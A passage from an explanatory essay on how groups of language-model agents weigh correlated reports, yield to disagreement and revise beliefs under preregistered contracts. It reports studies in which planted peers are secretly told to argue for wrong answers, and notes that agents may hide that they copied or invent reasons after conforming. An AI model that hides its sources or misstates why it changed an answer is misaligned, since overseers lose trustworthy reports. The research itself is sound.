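independent ones. Statisticians have long used this formula for survey samples, and Bara shows that it is exact for this model. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent reports. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation no number of reports is ever worth more than 2.

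Measured correlations between language models are often higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77, at which forecasts from three companies' models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, three people's forecasts would be worth about 2.1. These conversions are rough because errors in probability forecasts don't follow normal distributions.

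*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing models still helped, because errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth only about 1.1.

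Studies disagree about whether choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on multiple-choice questions are more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both could be right. *Correlated Errors* also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. Replacing weak agents with strong ones should therefore reduce errors, but the group may share more of those that remain.

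Some of this overlap probably exists because certain questions have a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate this effect from similarities between particular models. It compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with what their error rates would predict, given how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. The distinction helps an operator choose which models to combine. It matters less to a group that has to act on the majority's answer, because shared errors can make the majority wrong whatever their cause.

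### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of companies, which were fictional so that it could not know the answers from its training. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. Bara added a random error to each company's true revenue before writing the memos, so the memos were slightly wrong.

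Two programs then combined the reports. The naive program treated every report as independent, while the other discounted reports that came from the same memo. Each program produced a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time, and Bara measured the coverage, which is how often the range did contain it.

The naive program's coverage fell from 0.940 with one report per company to 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. Its range had become much narrower, although it had received hardly any new information. Coverage for the program that had information about the sources never fell below 0.850.

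Next, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the naive program had coverage of 0.400 and the other program 0.860. When each report came from its own memo, both programs reached 0.927. This is good evidence that the naive program failed because of the shared source, not the number of reports.

Knowing the sources only partly solved the problem, because the second program wrongly assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. The model's errors on repeated readings of one memo had a correlation of 0.719. On Bara's figures, the memo's own error alone gives a ρ of about 0.33, so any number of reports on one memo would be worth at most about three independent reports. The shared reading errors raise ρ to about 0.81, which lowers that limit to about 1.2.

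When Bara built this correlation into the program, coverage rose to between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara added this correction after seeing the first version fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies. The experiment used one small model and one kind of arithmetic, so the figures will differ for other groups. Still, having the same model reread a document seems a poor substitute for finding a second one.

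### Judging sources by wording

If nobody has recorded the sources, a group might assume that similar reports share a source and count them as one. Bara tested a program that does this by comparing the text of the agents' explanations. Each company had four reports, based either on one memo or on four. Bara separately varied whether the explanations were worded similarly.

Changing the wording altered the number of sources the program detected by 1.425 on average. Changing the true number of memos from one to four altered the count by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every threshold, the program either merged at least 85 per cent of pairs with different sources or split at least 85 per cent of pairs with the same source.

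This result is less serious than it looks, because Bara had replaced the agents' own explanations with fixed templates that contained no trace of the memos, so the program could use only the wording. The test shows that wording can mislead such a filter, but not how often this happens in practice.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested embedding models on news reports. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. They rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original report as they rated rewrites of that report. This is unsurprising, because two reporters who watch the same fire will both describe it.

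Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying. *SLiMFast* (2015), a system for combining conflicting data, relies on the idea that two sources that make the same mistakes are more likely to have copied from each other. When applied to online news portals, it found strong signs of copying among those that covered the same region or subject. This is consistent with Bara's proof, which concerns two agreeing reports with no track record behind them.

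Language models can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they have learned from similar data. Their agreement is weaker evidence whether they copied or not. A group can use shared mistakes as a sign of this only if it can tell which past answers were wrong.

### Counting each source once

A simple norm would be to count each source once, however many reports derive from it. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the prompt for an agent that combines the results of several attempts at a task includes a similar instruction, "Count evidence, not trajectories", where a trajectory is the record of one attempt. The prompt also includes an instruction to trust a tool's output over another agent's conclusions from it. In the pump case, this would have sent the lead agent back to the web page, where it could have read the model number.

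Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether counting each source once brings models closer to the right answer. They wrote 2,976 puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that issue three reports each. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The puzzles differ in how strongly the correctness of one report correlates with the correctness of others from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the three reports share a source label but err independently, like three separate tests by the same laboratory. At 1, they are always right or wrong together.

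Shao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of "yes" for every puzzle, and therefore the average error of any rule before they asked a model anything. The errors in this table are average squared distances from the exact probability:

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error: count all reports | Error: earliest report per source | Error: majority per source |
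|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

The second column shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing ones. For normal errors, the formula above gives 1.875 and 1.364 in the two middle rows, which is slightly too high for yes-or-no reports. Counting each source once is exactly right only in the bottom row.

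The models received a strict version of the norm, which was to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 puzzles where the correlation was 0, and their average error rose by 0.044. Without the instruction, both had been within 0.001 of the exact answer in almost every puzzle.

Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and all six reports are "yes". If the reports err independently, the odds of "yes" are about 41 to 1, a probability of 0.976. A model that uses only one report from each source discards four useful reports and gets odds of about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.775.

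The instruction had a different effect on weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level, and it gave three repetitions nearly as much weight as three separate reports. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were fully dependent. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability whatever the reports were. With independent reports, it followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 puzzles, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Yet its average error fell by 0.014. An operator who checked only whether the agents obeyed would have learned very little about whether the rule was helping.

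Judging by the table, a better version of the norm would give each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports. This avoids relying on an early report that the source's other two reports contradict. It does better than counting every report at all tested correlations of 0.3 or higher, and its worst result is better than that of either alternative. For a group that knows which reports share a source but not how strongly they depend on it, this looks like the best default of the three. Shao and colleagues calculated its errors but did not test it as an instruction to models.

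A milder note told the models that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped less than the strict instruction where a model was overcounting. Under full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the strict instruction.

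The puzzles were easier than real cases in one respect, because the prompts stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues reused 998 of the puzzles but described the dependence in words instead of stating it exactly. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998, but after the change Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Agents in a working group will rarely have even a verbal description of how dependent their reports are.

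### Recognising a common source and acting on it

Medical reviewers have long faced this problem, since one clinical trial often leads to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models count trials or papers. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model starts with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. It then receives either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

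GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of the two papers came from a different trial in all ten attempts, and it did equally well on an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. In separate calls, Krishna and colleagues asked it to assess the combined evidence after adding the later paper from the original trial. It marked that paper as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts across the three cases. It did not make this mistake with exact duplicates, so software that removes them would not have helped.

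Krishna and colleagues then added study identifiers and an instruction to group papers by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from four out of five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. The cases are few, and repeated attempts at one case show only how stable a model's answer is. But they show that a group can have the source information it needs on record and still count one study twice.

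Source labels can also make models too cautious. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao et al., 2026) measured how models count restated evidence. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that statements about sources can weaken the effect of truly distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. At most, this small loss would turn odds of 4 to 1 into about 3.5 to 1.

### Weighing a report by what it adds

Agents should weigh a report by what it adds to the evidence already counted. In Bayes' rule, this means calculating each new report's likelihood ratio given the earlier reports. Neither counting every report nor counting each source once is right in general.

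In the pump example, the first agent's report made the odds of approval 4 to 1. If the second agent repeats whatever it reads, its report is equally likely whether or not the pump has approval, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A second agent that opens the page and checks the model number might instead confirm 95 per cent of correct reports and half of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the odds rise to 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.88. If the lead agent had treated the second report as independent evidence, it would have reached odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

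For this calculation, the lead agent needs provenance, which shows that the second agent relied on the first agent's message or on the same page, and a model of dependence, which supplies the 95 per cent and the 50 per cent. Those figures could come from a record of how often such checks have caught errors. Bara's experiment showed that provenance alone doesn't determine the weight, because the program remained overconfident even with knowledge of the memos.

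It can be hard to tell whether agents' reports are independent. Two reports with different recorded sources may still depend on a third source that nobody recorded, as when two websites copy the same faulty catalogue. And if independent evidence carries more weight, an agent that wants to influence the group has a reason to hide that it copied. Bara leaves open how to design a system that removes this incentive.

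When the dependence between reports is unknown, the group can combine them in a way that is safe for any correlation. Engineers who fuse sensor readings use covariance intersection for this. Geometric pooling has a similar effect on credences, since two agents at 0.8 give a group credence of 0.8 however their evidence is related. But the group then also ignores genuine corroboration. This matters little for the water company, because an agent can look the pump up in the official register, which is likely to add more than any number of further opinions about the web page.

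## When an agent should change its mind because others disagree

An agent that weighs reports properly must still decide what to do when other agents reject its answer. Suppose one of the water company's agents has read a certificate and concluded that the pump is approved, and a colleague says it isn't. The colleague might offer new evidence, such as a different model number in the official register. It might instead make an argument from the page both agents have read, by pointing out that the dates on it show the certificate expired before the pump went on sale. Or it might say only that it has read the same page and disagrees.

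The agent can check new evidence and arguments for itself, and should change its answer if they hold up. Disagreement alone is harder to judge, because it adds no facts about the pump but may be a sign that the agent has made a mistake. Changing an answer only because others disagree is conformity, and philosophers differ on when it is reasonable.

### Equal weight or steadfastness

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. On the equal-weight view, each should now think the two answers equally likely. The argument runs as follows:

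- Before the dispute, each had good reason to think the other equally likely to be right about a question of this kind. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers.
- In judging who has made the mistake, neither may rely on the calculation in dispute.
- Apart from that calculation, nothing suggests that either friend is more likely to be wrong.
- Each should therefore give the other's answer as much weight as their own.

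The ban on relying on the disputed calculation matters most. Without it, the friend who got $43 could reason that since the answer is $43, the other friend, who got $45, must have made a mistake. A friend who had miscalculated could reason the same way.

Adam Elga gives a more general version. Before a disagreement, an agent can estimate how likely it would be to be right if such a disagreement arose, and that should be its credence once the disagreement occurs. If two agents are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, each should have a credence of 0.5 in its own answer when they disagree. If one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80, the more accurate agent should have a credence of about 0.69 in its own answer. If a friend claims that each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole bill, then under Elga's rule the other friend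 can stick with an answer of $43, because absurd answers usually come from slips.

Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in 2005, though he later gave disagreement more weight. The steadfast argument has different premises:

- What an agent should believe depends on what its evidence supports.
- If an agent has reasoned correctly from the evidence, another agent's mistake does not change what that evidence supports.
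- The correct reasoning also gives the agent grounds to think that the other has slipped.
- The agent that reasoned correctly may therefore keep its answer, and the other should change because the evidence is against it.

One objection is that an agent that has reasoned badly will usually think it has reasoned well, so it will also stand firm. Defenders reply that an agent can also break the rule "believe what the evidence supports" without noticing, and few people reject that rule. That seems fair as an account of what makes a belief rational, but it doesn't much help someone writing instructions for agents. The equal-weight view also has a problem. If two agents misread a page and reach credences of 0.9 and 0.7, splitting the difference gives 0.8, which the page doesn't support either. An agent can often reread a page for a fraction of a penny, so when it knows only that another agent disagrees,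 it should usually recheck the evidence before changing its mind.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents must have equal credences if they meet three conditions, even if they have seen different evidence. The first is that they have a common prior, meaning the same credences before any evidence arrives. The second is that both update by Bayes' rule. The third is that their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

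The proof starts with all the possibilities that remain open given only what is common knowledge. The first agent's private evidence divides these into groups, and the agent knows which group contains the truth. If its credence of 0.7 is common knowledge, it would have reached 0.7 whichever group contained the truth. Its credence given the whole set of possibilities is an average over the groups, so that is also 0.7. If the second agent's credence were 0.6, the same reasoning would make its credence given the whole set 0.6. But this is impossible, because agents who share a prior must give the claim the same credence given the same possibilities.

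Agreement between agents that share only their credences can be worthless. Suppose one agent knows the model number on a pump's certificate, another knows the number on the order form, and the pump is approved only if the two match. If there are only two possible numbers, both equally likely, each agent has a credence of 0.5 that the pump is approved, whichever number it sees. They announce their credences, agree and learn nothing, although exchanging the numbers would settle the matter.

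### One agent against 99 copies

Now suppose 100 copies of one model read the same files. Ninety-nine conclude that the pump has approval and one concludes that it doesn't. Suppose the model's usual answer to questions like this is right 80 per cent of the time.

Copies of a model come closer to having a common prior than most people do, and these copies have no private evidence, so ideal reasoners in their position would agree without communicating. Since the copies disagree, at least one of them has departed from Bayes' rule, perhaps because it happened to follow a different line of reasoning, but Aumann's theorem doesn't identify which one.

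A lone dissenter that applied the equal-weight view carelessly would treat the other 99 agents as peers with independent errors. Its vote would cancel one of theirs, and the remaining 98 would give odds of 4⁹⁸ to 1, or about 10⁵⁹ to 1, that the pump has approval. Elga's version gives much lower odds, because it depends on how often a lone dissenter turns out to be right. The 99 answers are overwhelming evidence of what the model usually concludes from these files, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, since the agreeing copies share their sources and training. If a lone dissenter is equally likely to appear whether the usual answer is right or wrong, the odds of approval are 4 to 1. If lone dissenters appear twice as often when the usual answer is wrong, the odds are only 2 to 1.

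The lone agent should probably change its answer in both cases, but the group's credence should be 0.8 or 0.67, not near-certainty. With 100 copies, unlike with 100 people, an operator can estimate the right figure by running them on many questions with known answers and counting how often the dissenter is right.

The steadfast view fits a case in which the lone agent noticed something the others missed, such as an expiry date in a footnote. But once that agent points to the footnote, the others have an argument they can check. Much of the conflict between the two views therefore disappears if someone asks the lone agent why it disagrees.

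### Information cascades

Yielding to other agents can mislead a group even when every agent reasons well. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described one way this happens, the information cascade. In a simple case, agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. "Yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and an agent with evenly balanced information follows its own signal.

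The first agent answers with its signal. The second also follows its own signal, because a signal that conflicts with the first answer leaves the evidence balanced. Suppose both answer "no". The third agent can infer that both signals were "no", which makes the odds of "no" (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If its own signal is "yes", the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, which still favours "no", so it answers "no" whatever its signal. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing about the third's signal from its answer and is in the same position, as is every agent after it.

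If the truth is "yes", the first two signals are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and every later agent then ignores its own signal and answers wrongly. If the first two signals disagree, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first, so a wrong cascade can still start later. A long line of agents therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent. A majority vote on 99 independent signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

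Each agent still does better by following the cascade. A late agent that follows it is right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it relied on its own signal. The group does badly because the later agents' signals never reach anyone else.

Strong evidence can break a cascade easily. After ten identical answers, an agent that counted each as an independent signal would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1, but the true odds are still 5.4 to 1. An agent whose source is right 90 per cent of the time has evidence worth 9 to 1, so it should contradict all ten if its source disagrees with them.

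### Repeated averaging

Agents that discuss a question over several rounds face a different problem. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent applies linear pooling in every round to its own credence and those of the agents it listens to:

pᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + wᵢₙpₙ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is agent i's credence in round t, and each agent has its own set of weights. If every agent gives its own credence some weight and can influence every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, they all approach the same credence.

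Suppose a lead agent exchanges credences with four searching agents that never hear from one another. The lead agent gives equal weight to all five credences, and each searching agent gives equal weight to its own and the lead agent's. If they keep averaging this way until they agree, the lead agent's starting credence has a weight of 5/13 in the consensus and each searching agent's has 2/13. If the lead agent starts at 0.9 and the others at 0.2, they settle at about 0.47, which is higher than the plain average of 0.34.

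The lead agent has two and a half times as much influence as any other agent because of its place in the network, whether or not it is more accurate. The agents also count the same evidence repeatedly, because the credence a searching agent receives from the lead agent already reflects the searching agent's own earlier credence. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that this kind of averaging leads very large groups to the truth only if the most influential member's share of the influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows, which doesn't happen in a group organised around one lead agent.

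In DeGroot's model, agents revise their credences by averaging, so the group's credence can never leave the range of its members' starting credences. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that with some families of language models, the probability given to the correct answer does leave that range. These models seem to move towards a view of their own as well as towards one another.

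### Following a majority when no answer is right

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly a majority alone influences an agent's choice. Each agent held one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z". A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

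Let m be the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picked the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0, an agent picks at random. At β = 1, when the group is almost evenly split, it picks each option about as often as the others do. Above 1, it exaggerates small majorities. For example, with β = 2 and a 60–40 split, it joins the majority about 69 per cent of the time.

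The majority force generally weakened as groups grew, until agreement became practically impossible at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but the newest of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from June 2024, so we can probably infer little about current agents from these limits.

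It is also unclear what sets the limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that models in large groups have trouble detecting a narrow majority but still follow a clear one. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks.

Joining the majority was not an error in this experiment, because neither option was better. A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real options, most of them political, and nine newer models. It needed one more number, h, for the model's own leaning:

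P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If h is 0.2, an agent is undecided when 60 per cent of the others oppose the option it leans towards. When the majority force is strong and the leaning is weak, a group can stay stuck on the option its members would not have chosen if they had started evenly split.

When groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between two opinions about gender, the result depended on how many agents started on each side. Groups that started evenly split always settled on the same side, but when 90 per cent started on the other side, virtually every group stayed there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion also moved a group to the opposite side, and it stayed there after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups chose renewable energy regardless of the starting split. This suggests that on questions of fact, starting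 with most agents wrong could outweigh a model's weak leaning towards the truth, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Misleading comments

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) used 480 workplace scenarios, each with a right answer. In one, a bank must decide how to handle a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous wallets. The paperwork is complete but the explanation is vague, so the right decision is to send the case for review.

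Four agents running the same model first decided alone whether to proceed, block or review. They then read comments, attributed to colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote. Each agent decided again and estimated what the others had privately decided. Finally, the agents saw the decisions that the others had actually recorded before reading any comments. As a control, Sheshanarayana and colleagues also tried neutral comments. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for five of the nine models:

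| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Ambiguous comments | After seeing private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 72.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 80.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 56.1 |

All nine models did 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points worse after the ambiguous comments. With Qwen-2.5-7B, 47.3 per cent of the groups went from at least three correct agents to at most one. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with neutral comments than with ambiguous ones, so extra text of any kind may explain its drop.

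Misreading other agents and yielding to them were separate weaknesses. Gemini-3.5-Flash was wrong about the majority view the others held privately 77 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, yet it gave up far fewer correct answers.

Seeing the private decisions repaired most of the damage in most models. Of the agents that had been right alone but wrong after the comments, 99.6 per cent recovered with Qwen-2.5-7B and 62.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. They had also just received three more answers, each right roughly three quarters of the time, and may have followed a better majority. The recovery therefore doesn't show that they corrected their picture of what the others thought.

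### Direct peer pressure

In other experiments, the peers stated their answers openly. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a quiz called KAIROS around each model's own answers. Simulated peers repeated the model's answer, gave the wrong alternative it found most tempting, or gave an easier alternative, which was the correct answer if the model had been wrong. After seeing the peers' answers, the models typically lost more correct answers than they gained.

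That result needs some care because a model can end up less accurate even if it is much more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one. If it is right on 75 questions out of 100, abandons a fifth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses 15 and gains 12.5. The peers were also poor guides by design, as each was right only about a third of the time. KAIROS also built up trust in a peer through its past agreement with the model rather than its past accuracy.

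Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one deciding agent the answers and reasons of five peers. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two such peers but collapsed with three. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

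In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. By contrast, Ko and colleagues' deciding agent still had two honest peers when its accuracy fell sharply, though its questions were much harder than judging lines.

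*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested language models on Asch's own task and found conformity rates statistically indistinguishable from zero in every model. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to follow the group, sometimes stating the correct length before giving the group's answer, while two Llama models did not change. Models may therefore reproduce a famous result because they recognise the study, so there is reason to be cautious about experiments that closely copy human ones.

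### Discussion that helped

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found that discussion improved answers. They ran over 10,000 communities, usually with 32 agents and eight rounds of discussion. Some communities discussed competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Others discussed political statements. In every round, each agent sent its current answer and one supporting reason to the agents it was connected to. Each connection was marked as friendly or unfriendly.

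On mathematics, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong with all four main models. To find out why, El and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts an agent's next answer from its own leaning and its connections' answers. Friendly agents had more influence when they held the correct answer than when they held the wrong one.

The difference was fairly small. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted weight on a friendly connection was 3.22 when the connection was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. Across the four models, the advantage of being right was between 11 and 17 per cent. Agents with wrong answers were still very persuasive, but a small advantage can matter over eight rounds.

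The formula leaves out what the messages said, so it can't show whether correct agents had an advantage because of the reasons they gave. El and colleagues also suggest that the groups may have benefited from the extra computation of answering repeatedly. Agents can grow more certain together without getting closer to the truth. On political statements, where no answer counted as correct, opinions also hardened, and for three of the four models, the groups drifted to the right.

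### What could reconcile the findings

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. *Physics of Agents* and De Marzo and colleagues' follow-up use formulas of the same form, which add a pull from other agents to the agent's own leaning. The outcome depends on whether the pull and the leaning tend to favour the truth.

The experiment with "k" and "z" had no correct answer. The comments in *Phantom Consensus* were designed to point to a wrong answer, and the KAIROS peers' answers had little connection to the truth. Only the mathematics communities exchanged answers and reasons from agents that had worked on the problem. An agent that gives its peers' messages the same weight in all these settings will benefit from discussion in the mathematics communities but do worse because of it in most of the others.

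The type of question probably matters too. A step in a calculation is often easier to check than to find, so a good reason can outweigh a majority. Whether a vague transfer needs review is more a matter of judgement, and an agent may have little except its colleagues' views to check its own against. The lines in Asch's task are easy to check, which fits with the models not following the majority there.

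This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would run the same communities on the same mathematics problems twice, once with agents sharing their reasons and once with them sharing only their answers. If correct agents lost their advantage without the reasons, the case for letting agents argue, and not just vote, would be much stronger.

### Norms and their costs

Agents should record a private answer, with its evidence, before they read anyone else's. This keeps a cascade from hiding what later agents knew, and in *Phantom Consensus* it made most of the damage repairable. It requires an additional answer from each agent, and it doesn't work when an agent needs another's output before it can start. It also helps little when the agents are copies that have read the same files.

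An agent that changes its answer should say whether it did so because of a new source, an argument, or only the number of agents that disagreed. Later agents can then avoid counting a change based only on numbers as further support. But bad reasons can also persuade. Ko and colleagues found that even a single wrong peer did more damage when it argued at greater length, so a short reason with a pointer to the evidence seems safer than a long argument. An agent might also invent an argument for a change it made to fit in, which is why some protocols block changes that lack support.

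When others disagree without giving reasons, an agent should check its work, then change its mind only as far as past results justify. Someone has to measure how often dissenters are right on questions with known answers, and measure again whenever the model or the type of task changes. Simply telling agents to be open-minded takes less work but is much less useful. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents told to be more open-minded became more willing to give up both good and bad positions on ethical cases.

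Finally, a group should not let repeated discussion determine how much each agent's view counts. It could combine the private answers once, weighted by accuracy, but would then lose anything the agents might have learned from each other. For important decisions, it may be better to let the agents talk, keep both their private answers and their answers after discussion, and check the evidence whenever discussion has reversed the private majority. That check takes time, and in mathematics it will often confirm that the discussion was right, but in a case like the bank transfer it could stop the payment.

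## Rules fixed in advance for changing a belief

Agents asked why they changed an answer can invent a reason, so a stricter approach takes the decision away from them. Before the discussion begins, a designer writes down what would justify a change, and a router blocks any change that doesn't meet those criteria. The agents can still say anything to one another, but talk alone doesn't alter the official record of what each believes.

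Alqithami's Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts (2026) is the most developed scheme of this kind. It resembles preregistration in science, where researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data so that they can't pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

### The parts of a contract

Each contract covers one agent and one question. The scheme has these parts:

- Hypotheses: a finite list of possible answers, such as "approved" and "not approved".
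- Credences: one for each hypothesis. The router stores them, and they count as the agent's beliefs whatever the agent itself would say.
- Evidence tokens: small records that software can check, such as a retrieved passage or the output of a tool. A token contains its type, content, origin and time, and a signature from the program that vouches for it.
- Triggers: conditions that permit a change, such as "a valid token contradicts 'approved'". In the contracts that Alqithami recommends, every trigger requires at least one valid token.
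- Permitted updates: the formula that the router applies to the credences when a given trigger is met.
- Priority order: a ranking that decides which trigger counts when the incoming messages meet several.
- Fallback: what the router does to the credences when no trigger is met or a proposed change fails its checks.
- Certificate: a note stored with each accepted change, naming the trigger and the tokens that justified it.

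A token is valid if it came from the stated source and nobody has altered it. A separate label records whether it supports or contradicts a hypothesis. A program can determine the label from structured output such as "status: refused", but interpreting ordinary prose usually requires a language model.

In the standard version, the router calculates each new credence itself. Alqithami also considers a simpler router that only inspects certificates, but an agent could then present a genuine token and submit any credence it liked.

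### Three rounds about one pump

Suppose a pump does not have approval, but an agent starts with a credence of 0.6 that it does. The agent's contract has two triggers. A valid token that contradicts "approved" divides the odds of approval by four, and a valid token that supports it multiplies them by four. If both kinds arrive together, the contradiction takes priority. The fallback moves the credence a tenth of the way towards 0.5. These formulas come from Alqithami's example about a disputed news story.

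| Round | What arrives | What the router applies | Credence in "approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.60 |
| 1 | Four peers say "not approved" and give no evidence | Fallback | 0.59 |
| 2 | A passage from the official register: application refused | Contradiction trigger | 0.26 |
| 3 | A genuine certificate for last year's model, labelled as support | Support trigger | 0.59 |

In round 1 the peers are unanimous and right, but they send no tokens, so the agent keeps its wrong belief. In round 2 the odds fall from 1.44 to 0.36, making "not approved" the more likely answer. In round 3 the router confirms that the certificate came from the manufacturer's page. But the model that labelled the certificate missed the model number, so the router accepts the certificate as support and undoes the correction.

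The contract did not prevent the mistake in round 3, but it left a record. The certificate cites the passage, so anyone who reads the passage can find the error and see which change to reverse.

If a peer had sent the register passage again in round 3, the priority order would have made the router ignore the mislabelled document. But the router would also have divided the odds by four a second time for the same passage, leaving a credence of about 0.08. To avoid this double counting, a contract needs either a list of tokens already used or a formula that gives the same result however often a token arrives.

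### What the router can guarantee

Alqithami proves that messages without valid tokens cannot change an agent's leading hypothesis. The proof assumes that every trigger requires a valid token, that the fallback leaves the leading hypothesis in place, and that the router carries out the contract correctly.

A stricter fallback also never lets such messages raise the agent's confidence, meaning its highest credence. This rules out squaring the odds, which would keep "approved" as the most probable option but raise the agent's credence in it from 0.6 to 0.69 in one round. A group under such contracts can't talk itself into a confident false belief, though it can keep one it already holds.

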